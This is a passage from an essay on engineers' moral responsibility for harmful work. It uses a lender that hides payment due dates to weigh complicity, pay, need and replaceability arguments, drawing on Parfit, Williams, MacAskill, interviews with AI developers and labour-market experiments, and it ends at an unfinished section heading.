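Parfit concluded that an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off. This view faces the same difficulty as the case of the three attackers who stabbed one victim. In Parfit's version, two gunmen shoot someone at the same time and either bullet alone would have killed, so neither gunman's act leaves the victim worse off. In 1984, Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He limited the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without that limit, Fred Astaire would count among the killers, because the victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Astaire had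 acted differently.

A team with one engineer to spare doesn't fit this test neatly. Any two of the 20 could stop the project by refusing together, so there are 190 smallest groups and no reason to choose one of them. Parfit recognised that cases like this required a further claim. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, a 2004 article in *Utilitas*, reports a more basic objection from Eggleston, that Parfit's claim about sets contradicts his reasons for rejecting shares because it makes mere participation matter. Parfit had already changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he wrote that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

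The gunmen are still plainly guilty, whatever the best explanation is. The difference a person makes is a good guide to which option does less harm, but it doesn't measure how much blame they deserve for their choice.

A recruit deciding whether to join will seldom know whether the project could succeed without them. If there is a 1-in-20 chance that it would fail without them, the expected harm of joining is $150,000 a year. This matches an equal share of the harm only by coincidence. If the chance were 1 in 4, the expected harm would be $750,000 a year.

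Very small risks matter too when people take them often enough. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any component with a one-in-a-million chance, each day, of failing and causing a catastrophe. With 100 reactors, say, and 100 such components in each, they would take that risk 10,000 times a day and could expect a catastrophe about every 100 days. An engineer who considered only one component would see almost no danger.

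Very small effects can add up in the same way. In another of Parfit's cases, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Once all have pressed, the victims are in severe pain. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as if they had tortured one victim severely. The lending company could divide its work similarly, with each of the 20 engineers making the date very slightly harder to find, so that each could truthfully say no borrower would have noticed their change.

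Holding all 20 engineers answerable for the whole is absurd only if it means each must repay the full $3 million in fees, for a total of $60 million. The borrowers should get back $3 million between them, and the engineers and the company could divide that bill. Lenk (1998), in *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts*, suggests that a duty to compensate divides more easily than moral responsibility does. In his example, wine-growers each agree to pour two litres of their best wine into a barrel for their vicar, but the vicar's first glass is pure water because every grower poured in water instead. Each grower could replace two litres of wine, but it would be strange to say that in a village of 50 each was only a fiftieth as dishonest as a lone cheat.

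Davis likewise says that blame, unlike a weight, does not necessarily get lighter for each person when more people share it. Among the 20 engineers, the one who thought of hiding the date still deserves much more blame than one who chose the colours, because blame depends on what each engineer did, knew and intended, not on how many colleagues they had.

### Parts that anyone could use

Some engineers say that their part was neutral and that the user decided what to do with it. This defence is strongest for general-purpose components, such as a menu library that thousands of apps use. It is also common for dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and military uses or, more loosely, both good and harmful ones.

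Davis replies that the defence can cover only misuse outside the engineer's control, not faults in the design or the uses the product was designed for. He adds that good engineers try to prevent misuse they can foresee, which is partly why scissors generally no longer have sharp tips.

Engineers can follow the example of the scissors only so far, because some tools are useful to wrongdoers for exactly the reasons they are useful to everyone else. The cost of a safeguard and the proportion of harmful uses both matter. The author of an ordinary menu library bears little responsibility if a lender uses it to hide due dates, but an engineer who adds a setting that moves payment dates three menus down would struggle to name a customer with an innocent use for it.

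### How AI developers describe their part

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems about how far their responsibility extends. The participants, all but one of them men, came from four continents and included four university researchers, seven contributors to open-source projects and employees of eight companies.

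Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large programs into modules so that each person can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Widder and Nafus argue that this habit also shapes what developers feel responsible for. One participant, speaking of general-purpose tools, compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to produce gun barrels. He didn't know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". Another had built a machine-translation demonstration from existing components. He expected the next engineer to know about bias in translations, and thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible.

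Even developers close to the customer placed responsibility elsewhere. The technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that program managers acted as intermediaries between the engineers and the users. This let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects", and the company was changing its process to keep him out of customer conversations altogether.

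Other participants accepted more responsibility. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face-detection software into software that identifies people. A determined customer could still build the missing part, but it would take more work. This is a good answer to the pipe-maker's assumption that a supplier who cannot prevent a misuse can do nothing about it.

The study shows how these developers talked about their responsibility. It can't establish how common their views are, because it included only 27 people, some of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts. It also can't show that modular work causes these views, since people who prefer not to think about customers may seek out modular work.

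Recent papers repeat the finding more than they test it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) restates it. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions that prevent accountability for AI, and cites Widder and Nafus on how responsibility becomes diluted within and between organisations. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly blame another, and attributes this partly to poor record-keeping. If that is right, better records would make it somewhat easier to establish who is to blame, though they wouldn't make anyone feel more responsible.

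### When is ignorance an excuse?

The technical lead turned a blind eye, but according to Thompson, ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Ignorance is deliberate when, for example, people arrange matters so that they can later deny knowing, and negligent when they fail to find out what they should have known. People can be responsible even if they didn't foresee the exact act that did the damage. If an oil company rewards crews for finishing quickly, its executives should expect somebody to neglect safety, even if they can't predict who will skip which procedure.

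Davis thinks engineers almost always know what their work is for, because good engineering requires understanding where a part will fit. He concedes that some military projects reportedly keep the purpose from most participants.

Many AI developers may have a better excuse than he suggests. Some of the developers Widder and Nafus interviewed could not find out where their software went, and one said he would really like to know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why organisations that use AI may also be unaware of its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons, or a risk may appear only when components from different suppliers interact. The paper proposes allocating responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

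How much a person should find out depends on how serious the possible harm is, how clear the warning signs are and how hard it would be to ask. One of the AI developers had a client who wanted software for "object tracking". When she watched the client's videos, she saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night. The system would record them as doing nothing whenever they took a break. The project's name had hidden this, but anyone who opened the files could have seen it.

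Suppose an engineer at the lending company is told to "move secondary items off the front page", and the list includes the payment due date. It is odd for a lender to call a due date secondary, and asking why would take five minutes. With 100,000 borrowers affected, not asking is negligent. A colleague who suspects the reason and asks to be left out of the planning meetings is deliberately ignorant, and is hardly less responsible than someone who attended. The engineer who wrote the app's font software has a real excuse, but only until they learn of the complaints about missed payments. If they keep improving the app for the company after that, they know what they are helping it do.

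## Does being paid for the work excuse it?

An engineer who knows exactly what the payment screen does can still tell the angry borrower that it was a job, and that engineers have to earn a living like everyone else. The engineer might mean that an employer who buys someone's labour takes over responsibility for what it produces, or that people have to honour a contract they have signed. The engineer might instead mean that they wanted only the salary and had nothing against the borrowers, or that they needed the money, which is the most promising of these defences.

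### Selling labour

Under American and English law, an employer usually owns the code its engineers write and is liable for many of the wrongs its employees commit at work. The employees generally remain liable as well. A delivery driver who carelessly runs somebody over is still responsible for it, even if the victim sues the delivery company because it has more money.

Hired killing is the usual test case for whether responsibility passes to the buyer. In Gardner's example, the client who pays for a death is an accomplice and the hitman is the killer. Paying makes the client responsible too, but the hitman is no less responsible. Criminal law often treats a killing as worse if it was done for payment. In England and Wales, judges deciding the minimum term for an adult murderer commonly start from 15 years, but they start from 30 if the murderer killed for payment. German law lists greed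 among the motives that turn a killing into murder.

Nobody at the lending company is nearly as bad as a hitman. The comparison shows only that payment does not by itself move responsibility from the person who does something to the person who pays for it. The philosopher Michael Cholbi gives a milder example in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*. Accounting is a respectable career, he writes, but keeping the books for the Mafia is wrong. The bookkeeper, much like the engineer, does ordinary office work and hurts nobody directly.

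Labour also differs from most things people sell. A carpenter who sells a ladder has no say in what happens to it next, but an engineer has to turn up every day to do the work, and could stop on any of those days.

### Promising to do wrong

If the recruit has already signed the contract, that promise seems a more respectable reason to do the work than money, because people ought to keep their promises even when that becomes inconvenient.

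Courts will not enforce a contract to commit a crime. In 1725 an English highwayman sued his partner for a share of their takings, and the court dismissed the suit and fined the lawyers who brought it. But the lending company's contract is lawful, so the question is whether a promise to do something wrong is morally binding.

The old example of a promise to do wrong is Herod's. In the Gospels, he promises a girl whatever she asks for, and has John the Baptist beheaded because she asks for his head. Thomas Aquinas thought Herod was wrong to keep his oath, and few philosophers would disagree, though they differ about why. Many say a promise to wrong somebody never binds. Margaret Gilbert, who objected to Kutz's account of Dresden, holds that even an immoral agreement leaves the parties owing each other something, although morality can require them to break it.

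Neither view does much to excuse the recruit, because the borrowers never agreed to anything. If a promise to the managers could cancel an engineer's duty to the borrowers, anyone could make it acceptable to cheat a stranger by first promising a friend to do it.

The contract may still matter in smaller ways. An engineer who signed in good faith, before learning about the hidden dates, may owe the company proper notice and an orderly handover of harmless work. The contract might also require the engineer to repay a $15,000 signing bonus for leaving within a year, but that is a financial pressure like any other and doesn't create a duty to write the code.

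### Wanting only the money

The recruit could truthfully say that they bear the borrowers no ill will, and a hired killer who has never met the victim could say the same. The killer's motive is the fee, but they still intend the death, because the client won't pay without it.

The recruit's position is a little better than that. The salary is the same whether or not anybody pays late. The recruit intends to hide the date, since that is the job, and expects the fees without needing them. This would change if the company paid its engineers a bonus of 1 per cent of the late fees. On $3 million in fees the bonus would be $30,000, and an engineer who wanted it would want borrowers to miss the date. Even without a bonus, some accounts of complicity would not excuse the recruit. Grisez judged the cooperation of the agency manager in his example to be formal, even though she found the client's request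 repugnant and wanted only to win the contract.

Saying "I only wanted the money" answers a charge of malice but not one of indifference, which may be no better. People can have some sympathy for a person who kills in a rage after real provocation, but very little for someone who would have killed anybody for the same fee. This is probably one reason courts punish contract killers so severely.

### How much need is enough?

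Norman Schultz, a former philosophy instructor, argues that a legal job is clearly wrong to take if it harms people, requires intentional deception, and plays a key role in a morally troubling industry. Building the payment screen seems to meet all three conditions. In *Moral Decision-Making for a Job Search*, Schultz answers the reply "I need this job" by saying that an assassin or a human trafficker could say the same. He suspects that the unethical job is usually just the best-paid one on offer.

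This is fair to the recruit but too hasty as a general answer, because some people do need a particular job. The comparison with an assassin is persuasive partly because killing is so grave that hardly any need could excuse it. English law does not accept even a threat of death as a defence to murder. A much weaker need might still excuse a lesser wrong, such as hiding a due date.

Money troubles don't amount to duress in law, and the broader moral concept of duress also depends on the difference between a threat and an offer. Refusing a threat makes people worse off, while refusing an offer leaves them where they were. The lending company has made the recruit an offer, and turning it down means earning $140,000 instead of $160,000.

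Suppose an engineer already works at the company when the managers decide to hide the date. She has two children, household costs of $6,000 a month, $9,000 in savings and no other job offer. Her choice is much more like a threat, because if she resigns, she has about six weeks before she starts missing mortgage payments, and she may eventually lose her home.

New York's "person of reasonable firmness" standard suggests comparing the two by asking whether the engineer would lose something by refusing that most decent people would not give up to prevent the same harm. Few parents would let their children lose their home to spare several thousand strangers a $30 fee each. Many people would also take the recruit's extra $20,000, but they would find it hard to claim that they had no fair chance to refuse it. The size of the harm matters as much as the size of the loss. The servant who held his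 master's ladder also feared dismissal, but that fear does not excuse helping with a rape.

The answer can change with fairly ordinary facts about a person's life:

- **Savings** buy time. With $36,000 in the bank, the engineer could last six months, and her situation would be a reason to start looking for another job at once more than a reason to write the code.
- **Dependants** raise the cost of refusing and put part of it on people who had no choice. Some of the borrowers have children too, though.
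- **Visas** can create a pressure that savings don't relieve. A worker in the United States on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.
- **Another job offer** defeats most pleas of need, even if the pay is somewhat lower.

Need also excuses harmful work only for a limited time. The engineer with the mortgage should be applying for other jobs while she does the work, and doing no more of it than she must. If she is still there two years later with a year's savings, need no longer excuses her. Creating one's own need also weakens the excuse, just as people can lose the legal defence of duress by recklessly exposing themselves to threats. Someone who takes the lending job and then buys a house they can afford only on that salary has chosen much of the pressure they are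 under.

### The prison aide and the engineer

For *Dirty Work* (2021), the journalist Eyal Press interviewed people with far less choice than most engineers. The sociologist Everett Hughes had coined the term "dirty work" after talking to Germans about the Nazi period. Press uses it for morally troubling work, such as jobs in prisons and slaughterhouses, that society depends on and tacitly condones but would rather not hear much about.

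In the Aspen Institute's *Essential Jobs, Inequality, and “Dirty Work”* (2021), the transcript of a talk, Press describes a mental health aide at a Florida prison. She took the job, which paid $12 an hour, after the 2008 financial crash because she had two children and her husband was out of work. When she complained that staff were keeping her out of the recreation yard, the guards began leaving her alone with the prisoners. She later learned that guards were locking mentally ill prisoners in a scalding shower as punishment, and that one of them, Darren Rainey, had died there. She said nothing because she was afraid of losing her job, and her colleagues on the mental health staff also kept quiet.

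Press thinks people should hesitate before judging workers who need a low-wage job and have no better choices, but he doesn't conclude that such workers are blameless. A New York Times review quoted by Public Radio Tulsa's *Dirty Work* credits him with seeing "fine-grained degrees of culpability and exculpation". He also wants people higher up to share the blame. In BloombergQuint's *From Meatpacking to Prisons, Some Americans Are Stuck Doing the Dirtiest Jobs*, he suggests people like to blame those at the bottom because they would rather not look at their own part as voters.

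Press also spoke to engineers who had exposed mass surveillance projects, but decided that their work did not really count as dirty work. According to McBain (2021), in *How our lives depend on dirty work*, his reason was that such jobs remain enviable, and that high pay and status protect people from stigma. Stigma depends on what other people think of engineers, which may differ from what engineers deserve. A full-time worker on $12 an hour earns about $25,000 a year. The recruit's extra $20,000 is four-fifths of that, on top of the $140,000 they could earn elsewhere. The aide has a much better excuse, even though what she kept quiet about was far worse than late fees and strangers would probably think less of her job than of the recruit's.

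Cholbi similarly argues that people with more opportunities have to contribute more through their work. He is discussing how much good people must do, and he allows them wide freedom to choose a career that suits them. But the work can't be wrong in itself, so he would exclude jobs that involve cheating people.

### What employers pay for immoral work

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested an idea that goes back to Adam Smith, that employers have to pay more for disreputable work because many people won't do it. In their model, a worker accepts a job if

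wage − effort − (aversion × immorality) ≥ value of the next best option

Here "immorality" is how bad people think the job is, and "aversion" is how much this worker minds doing immoral work. If the lending job and its alternative are equally tiring, the recruit will take the lending job as long as avoiding it is worth less than $20,000 a year to them. If enough workers care, the model predicts that immoral jobs will pay more and that the people who mind least will do them.

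The economists asked 177 students in Zurich to rate 20 industries from −1 (very moral) to 1 (very immoral). They compared the ratings with pay in the Swiss Labour Force Survey from 2010 to 2016. The table lists the six industries they had expected the students to rate as immoral, and roughly how much more each paid per hour than other Swiss industries, after allowing for factors such as age, education, experience and region.

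| Industry | Students' rating | Extra hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons manufacturing | 0.71 | 15% |
| Tobacco manufacturing | 0.47 | 29% |
| Tobacco wholesale | 0.44 | 28% |
| Gambling and betting | 0.42 | 12% |
| Credit granting | 0.15 | 28% |
| Banking (monetary intermediation) | 0.11 | 26% |

Across all 20 industries, pay was 14.8 per cent higher for each increase of one standard deviation in perceived immorality. The economists had chosen these industries themselves, so they repeated the exercise with a second list of 50, which overlapped slightly with the first. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis picked ten of the 50, and the economists drew the other 40 at random. The estimate fell to 7.4 per cent when students rated the industries, and to 9.1 per cent when the raters were 303 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. The recruit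 would earn about 14 per cent more at the lending company than elsewhere, which is an unremarkable premium by these standards.

The table also gives reason for caution, because students thought gambling much worse than lending, yet the premium for lending was more than twice as large. Finance pays well for many reasons, and a survey cannot separate all of them from people's moral reluctance.

Schneider and colleagues therefore set up laboratory labour markets in which they could vary the morality of a job and keep everything else the same. They first had 240 participants play a game in which each reported the roll of a die and earned more for a higher number, but a lie could reduce a donation to UNICEF for treating children with malaria. Sixty-six participants (27.5 per cent) lied to earn more.

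The participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for work as advisers. An adviser recommended one of ten options to a client who didn't know what any of them did. Nine options paid the client one Swiss franc (about a dollar) and added one child's treatment to the donation. The tenth paid the client nothing and took one treatment away from the donation. In some groups, advisers had to recommend a good option. In the others, they had to recommend the bad one and state in writing that it would save the most children. After each round, everyone in the group saw photographs of the workers and learned who had taken the job.

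Wages for the honest job settled near 2.90 francs a round. The dishonest job paid about 2.60 francs more on average, and the gap did not narrow as people gained experience. Those who had lied about the die offered to do the dishonest job in 91 per cent of rounds, compared with 62 per cent for everyone else. About a fifth of the others never offered to do it, although they could see other participants making money from it. The two groups behaved alike when the job was honest.

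Refusing the dishonest job might leave fewer clients with bad advice. A second experiment, with 354 participants, removed that reason to refuse. Each market had four jobs to fill in every round, and a computer took any that people turned down. The immoral job was to send Americans a false statement playing down how many children die from gun violence, and to move 0.60 francs from a donation for Everytown for Gun Safety to the National Rifle Association, which opposes gun restrictions. Workers could reduce the transfer to 0.40 francs by giving up 0.20 francs of their own. A moral version of the job involved a true statement and moved 0.40 francs the other way, which workers could raise to 0.60 by giving up 0.20.

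The immoral job paid about half a franc more than the moral one, and in the last five rounds its wage was still 1.59 times as high. Someone who cared only about results should have found the two jobs equally attractive, since each offered the same chance to do some extra good at the same price. Many people apparently dislike taking part in immoral work even when their refusal changes nothing. Participants who had lied in the die game were 21.5 percentage points more likely than the others to do the immoral job.

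Workers who took the immoral job were more willing than those in the moral job to give up money for a better result, the opposite of what the economists expected. Workers gave up money to limit the harm in about 34 per cent of the immoral jobs, but to increase the benefit in only 17 per cent of the moral ones. Schneider and colleagues tentatively suggest that higher wages may explain part of this gap, which shrank to about 10 percentage points and lost statistical significance once they controlled for wages. They also suggest that people doing the immoral job may have wanted to make up for it, and that people doing the moral job may have felt they had already done enough.

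This gives slight support to the hope that engineers inside a harmful company will reduce the harm it does. But in about two-thirds of the immoral jobs, the full harm still occurred, even though limiting it would have cost only 0.20 francs.

### Does a high salary show that the engineer knew?

The extra $20,000 was a weak sign to the recruit that something was wrong, although the borrower might argue that the recruit should have heeded it. Wages depend on what all the available workers will accept, so a premium can reflect other people's reluctance, whatever the person who took the job knew or felt. Participants in the laboratory had read exactly what their jobs involved, whereas a job applicant sees a salary that might be high because the hours are long, the skills are rare or the company is very profitable. The Swiss figures also measure only how immoral an industry seems to outsiders,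 who may be mistaken.

An unexplained premium is still a reason to ask questions, particularly if the company struggles to keep staff. If the recruiter says some people are uncomfortable with the product, the applicant should find out why before accepting. Not asking would be negligent, much like not asking why a lender considers its due dates "secondary items".

The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that extra pay makes up for the unpleasantness of doing wrong. The work tends to go to people who mind it less, so some of them would have done it for less money. The premium also compensates only the worker, not the borrowers.

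### Pay as a partial excuse

A better version of the pay defence starts from the fact that most people must work for somebody else and have little say over which jobs exist. When losing a job can mean losing a home, employers have great power over what their staff will agree to do. Someone who does wrong under that pressure acts less freely than someone with a private income, and the managers who use the pressure deserve more of the blame.

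Lepora and Goodin's formula can represent this as a lower score for responsibility. Suppose the engineer with the mortgage codes the payment screen, and we score her responsibility at 0.4 because of the pressure she is under. With the same invented scores as before for badness and contribution, she is still complicit, but her blame is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.08, compared with 0.2 for an engineer under no pressure.

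This is a good argument, but it depends entirely on need. The engineer would have the same excuse if the company paid her in groceries. A bigger salary doesn't strengthen the excuse, which depends on how badly off she would be if she refused. The recruit would earn $140,000, so the excuse is very weak in their case. Cases in between are harder. An engineer paying for a parent's medical treatment might need another $20,000 quite badly, even with a salary that most people would envy.

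### Giving the money away

Suppose the recruit plans to give the extra $20,000 to charity. This answers the accusation of greed, and the recruit might also use it to justify taking the job. Cholbi describes the view that people must choose the work that does the most good overall, so some should earn a lot in order to donate it. He rejects this view as too demanding, but a recruit who accepted it would need to compare the good the donation does with the harm the job does.

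Only the additional $20,000 counts in the lending company's favour, because the recruit could also donate from a $140,000 salary. With a 1-in-20 chance of being needed, the expected harm of joining was $150,000 a year, so each extra dollar donated would have to do 7.5 times as much good as a dollar left with a borrower. A very effective charity working with the world's poorest people might manage that. If the project needed all 20 engineers, each extra dollar would have to do 150 times as much good, which a charity is much less likely to achieve.

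Participants in the second laboratory market could also have taken the better-paid immoral job and given their wages away. Schneider and colleagues point out that this would have reduced the premium they found. Either few participants thought of doing this, or the idea did not overcome their reluctance to take the job.

Even if the recruit's donations do more good than the work does harm, the borrowers can object that they are paying for someone else's generosity. A pickpocket who gives the stolen money to a hospital has still wronged the victims. It would be better for the recruit to pay the borrowers back, although $20,000 would refund only about 667 of the 100,000 fees. Planning this in advance would also be odd, since a recruit who intends to refund the fees already thinks that the company shouldn't be charging them.

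## Does it matter that someone else would do the job?

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who cannot find a job. George is in poor health, and his wife has to go out to work, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the research will continue whatever George decides, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a man who has no such scruples and would pursue the work with more zeal.

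The recruit similarly told the angry borrower that the company would have hired another engineer and the borrower would have paid the same $30. This is the replaceability argument, the claim that taking a harmful job does little or no harm because someone else would otherwise take it. George has a stronger version of the argument than the recruit, since his refusal would apparently speed up the weapons research.

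A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would think it obvious that George should accept. Williams doubted that this was even the right answer. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what others do if we decline. If George has to drop his deepest convictions whenever a rival's enthusiasm changes which choice has the better consequences, his actions no longer come from anything he believes in. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

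Williams did not think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his companion example, a captain is about to shoot 20 captives and offers to free 19 of them if Jim, a passing traveller, shoots one himself. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, points out that Williams thought Jim probably should. Williams's complaint was that utilitarians find the choice too easy. Jim also has a stronger case for accepting than George does, because the captives beg him to and he can see exactly what will happen if he refuses. George would spend years on the work because of a colleague's guess about a rival.

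But integrity cannot be the whole explanation. If the job were wrong only because it conflicted with George's convictions, his rival, who has no scruples about it, could take it with a clear conscience. It seems backwards that a lack of scruples would make the job acceptable. If George has a good reason to refuse, it must involve what the weapons would do to people.

### A hundred bandits and their beans

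Jonathan Glover examined the defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). People who say this may mean that their own contribution is too small to matter, or that somebody else would make it if they didn't. Glover thought these claims needed different answers.

Glover answered the claim about small contributions with an example much like Parfit's thousand torturers. A hundred armed bandits each steal a bowl of 100 beans from a different villager. A week later they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers end up as hungry as before, though none of them could notice the loss of one bean. Glover concluded that a bandit who takes an unnoticeable amount is responsible for a fraction of a noticeable harm.

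Counting each person's fraction of the harm doesn't help when someone else would have done the whole job. For those cases, Glover considered side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work may encourage others to refuse, and one who accepts may make the work look more respectable. Glover also discussed a stricter rule, which he named after Solzhenitsyn's remark about not letting a lie come into the world through oneself. He was reluctant to treat this rule as absolute, because always following it would sometimes mean letting something much worse happen.

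### The engineer who gives her salary away

MacAskill defends the replaceability argument for people who want to do as much good as they can. His example is Sophie, who could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. The company's emissions harm everyone slightly by warming the climate. If she turns the job down, another engineer will take it and the company will emit just as much, or perhaps more, since Sophie cares about the climate and her replacement probably doesn't. So if she accepts, nobody is worse off and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill adds that the world's poorest people, if they understood the facts, would all tell her to take the job.

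Taking some jobs changes who gets hurt, even if the total harm stays the same. A trader who speculates in wheat makes different trades than her replacement would have, so different people go hungry. MacAskill thinks taking the job can still be right if she foresees the harm but does not intend it. He compares a trader who does less harm than her replacement would to someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, he thinks her donations must do much more good than her trading does damage.

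MacAskill offers Oskar Schindler as a real example. Schindler ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. Few people think Schindler should have refused because the Nazis were evil. In reply to Williams, MacAskill cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving.

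Schindler is a good counterexample to the claim that working for a wicked organisation is always wrong, but he is a poor model for the recruit, who plans to do the job well. An engineer who imitated Schindler would take the lending company's salary and secretly make the due dates easy to find. MacAskill's argument also concerns what an altruistic person has most reason to do. If the recruit spends the extra $20,000 on a car, hiring this engineer instead of another doesn't benefit the borrowers or anyone else.

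### Would someone else really take the job?

MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that used the replaceability argument in its early years. In 2015 its other founder, Benjamin Todd, partly withdrew the argument in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He conceded that the organisation had sometimes presented a "misleadingly simple" view and had used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. Todd apologised, mainly because he feared the argument had put people off useful jobs by persuading them that they would make no difference.

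He still thinks people should compare what happens if they take a job with what happens if they don't. But the comparison shows only that a worker's real effect is smaller than it looks. The reduction may be modest, and even half of a large harm is still large. If the first choice turns an offer down, the employer may find nobody else at that salary, or may have to settle for someone noticeably worse. Whoever takes the job instead leaves another one empty, with effects that are hard to trace. Todd suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

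Some employers would not hire anyone else in place of a person who turned them down, so they would have one fewer worker. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn observes that many firms have no fixed number of places to fill and hire everyone they can find who is good enough. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, which he does not consider unethical.

Other firms hire fewer people as wages rise, and for these Kuhn uses the textbook model of supply and demand. One more person willing to do a type of work pushes its wage down slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some existing workers leave. In that model, the number of people doing the work rises by

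demand elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where elasticity measures how strongly employers or workers respond to a change in wages. If both respond equally, each additional willing worker adds half a worker to the industry. If employers would hire anyone good enough at the going wage, the fraction is close to 1. Replacement is complete only if employers want a fixed number of people whatever the wage, or if workers are so sensitive to pay that the smallest rise brings in a substitute.

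In a comment on Kuhn's post, Todd put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8. Another commenter doubted that any firm's standard for "good enough" stays fixed for long, since firms can adjust it to the supply of applicants. If so, firms like Jane Street would be closer to the ordinary model. Neither comment supports a figure near zero.

### What refusing would save the borrowers

A month's delay to the lending software would save borrowers $250,000. Suppose the recruit's refusal has a 50 per cent chance of causing that delay while the company looks for someone else. The expected harm avoided is 0.5 × $250,000 = $125,000. Refusing costs the recruit $20,000 a year in pay. If a dollar matters equally to the recruit and to a borrower, any chance of delay above 8 per cent would justify giving up a year's extra pay.

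If we treat Todd's range as the chance that the company is one engineer short for a month, the answer is between $50,000 and $200,000. This is a rough estimate because his figures describe whole job markets. Other assumptions change the answer more, and some reverse it.

| If the recruit refuses | Change in borrowers' losses in the first year |
|---|---|
| An equally good engineer starts the same day | None |
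| There is a one-in-two chance of a month's delay | $125,000 less |
| The company hires nobody, and 19 engineers do ten months' work for 20 | About $132,000 less |
| The replacement starts on time but hides the date 3 per cent less effectively | $90,000 less |
| There is a one-in-two chance of a month's delay, but the replacement's design catches 20 per cent more borrowers | $450,000 more |

The last row of the table resembles George's situation. The rival's version would take $3.6 million a year from borrowers. Even allowing for the possible delay, they would lose $450,000 more in the first year and $600,000 more in every year after that. Because the delay happens only once and a worse design costs people money every year, a replacement that is even 1 per cent more harmful would do more harm over five years than the expected delay would prevent.

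Comparing the recruit with the rival who would otherwise get the job usually gives the recruit a reason to turn it down. The company presumably chose the recruit as the best candidate, and in a job that consists of hiding due dates, the best candidate is likely to be the one who hides them best. To argue that the rival would do more harm, the recruit needs evidence about the rival or a definite plan to do the job differently.

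### A job that the argument could not defend

If an altruist can justify working for a petrochemical company by taking the place of someone less altruistic, the same argument seems to justify working for a drug cartel. *If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn’t work…*, a post about Wall Street jobs on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, objects that this argument has no moral limit. You can defend doing anything, as long as someone equally qualified would otherwise do it and you think you are kinder than they are. The post mentions Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug trafficker, who paid for houses, schools and health centres and probably saw himself as a benefactor.

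MacAskill does set a limit. He calls careers such as contract killing and child trafficking "reprehensible" and says the reasons against them are much stronger than those against "controversial" ones. He also expects that a morally sensitive person could not bear such work, and that it would make other people less willing to give. The Uehiro post replies that plenty of people do dreadful things while thinking well of themselves, and that bankers don't have very good reputations either.

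In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a better limit on when replaceability counts. On his view, reprehensible jobs involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights. In controversial jobs, the harm is indirect and depends on circumstances, and replaceability can count. The post's author answered with an example in which ten killers each give the victim a dose of poison too weak to kill alone. All ten have reprehensible jobs, even though none of them commits the whole murder.

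This example doesn't refute Chappell's test, because each poisoner takes part in a plan to kill somebody, which is wrong however small the dose. Todd similarly argues that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it would still be wrong for you to shoot the victim first. On this test, Sophie can appeal to the fact that someone else would do her job, but the recruit mostly can't, because petrochemicals do harm as a by-product of something people want, whereas the payment screen is meant to mislead its users.

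### Two sides of the river

Jewish law has a long debate about when it is wrong to help someone sin. The Bible forbids putting a stumbling block before the blind, and the rabbis took this to include helping people to sin. In the Babylonian Talmud (Avodah Zarah 6b), Rabbi Natan applies the rule to someone who hands a cup of wine to a nazirite, a person who has vowed not to drink it. The other rabbis object that the nazirite could have fetched the wine himself. The Talmud answers that the two are on opposite sides of a river, so the nazirite could not have reached the wine without help.

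So if both are on the same bank, handing over the cup does not break the biblical rule. This gives the replaceability argument considerable support, but many later authorities held that a lesser, rabbinic rule still forbids helping someone who could have sinned without help.

The recruit's situation is closer to one in which the sinner does need help, but several people are willing to give it. Judah Rosanes, an Ottoman rabbi who died in 1727, considered a Jew who wants to borrow from another Jew at interest. Jewish law forbids both the borrowing and the lending. Rosanes argued that a lender who agrees breaks the biblical rule even though the borrower could find another Jewish lender, because the other lenders would be breaking it too. Other authorities disagreed.

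The rule concerns leading someone into sin, so it does not cover what the recruit owes the borrowers. But Rosanes's reasoning is persuasive outside religious law too. The managers cannot write the software themselves, so they need an engineer who will. If every candidate were excused because another would take the job, all of them would be free to help, and the managers could always fill it. The fact that someone else is willing to do wrong is a much weaker excuse than the fact that the wrong could be done without any help.

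### Eight people and eight mice

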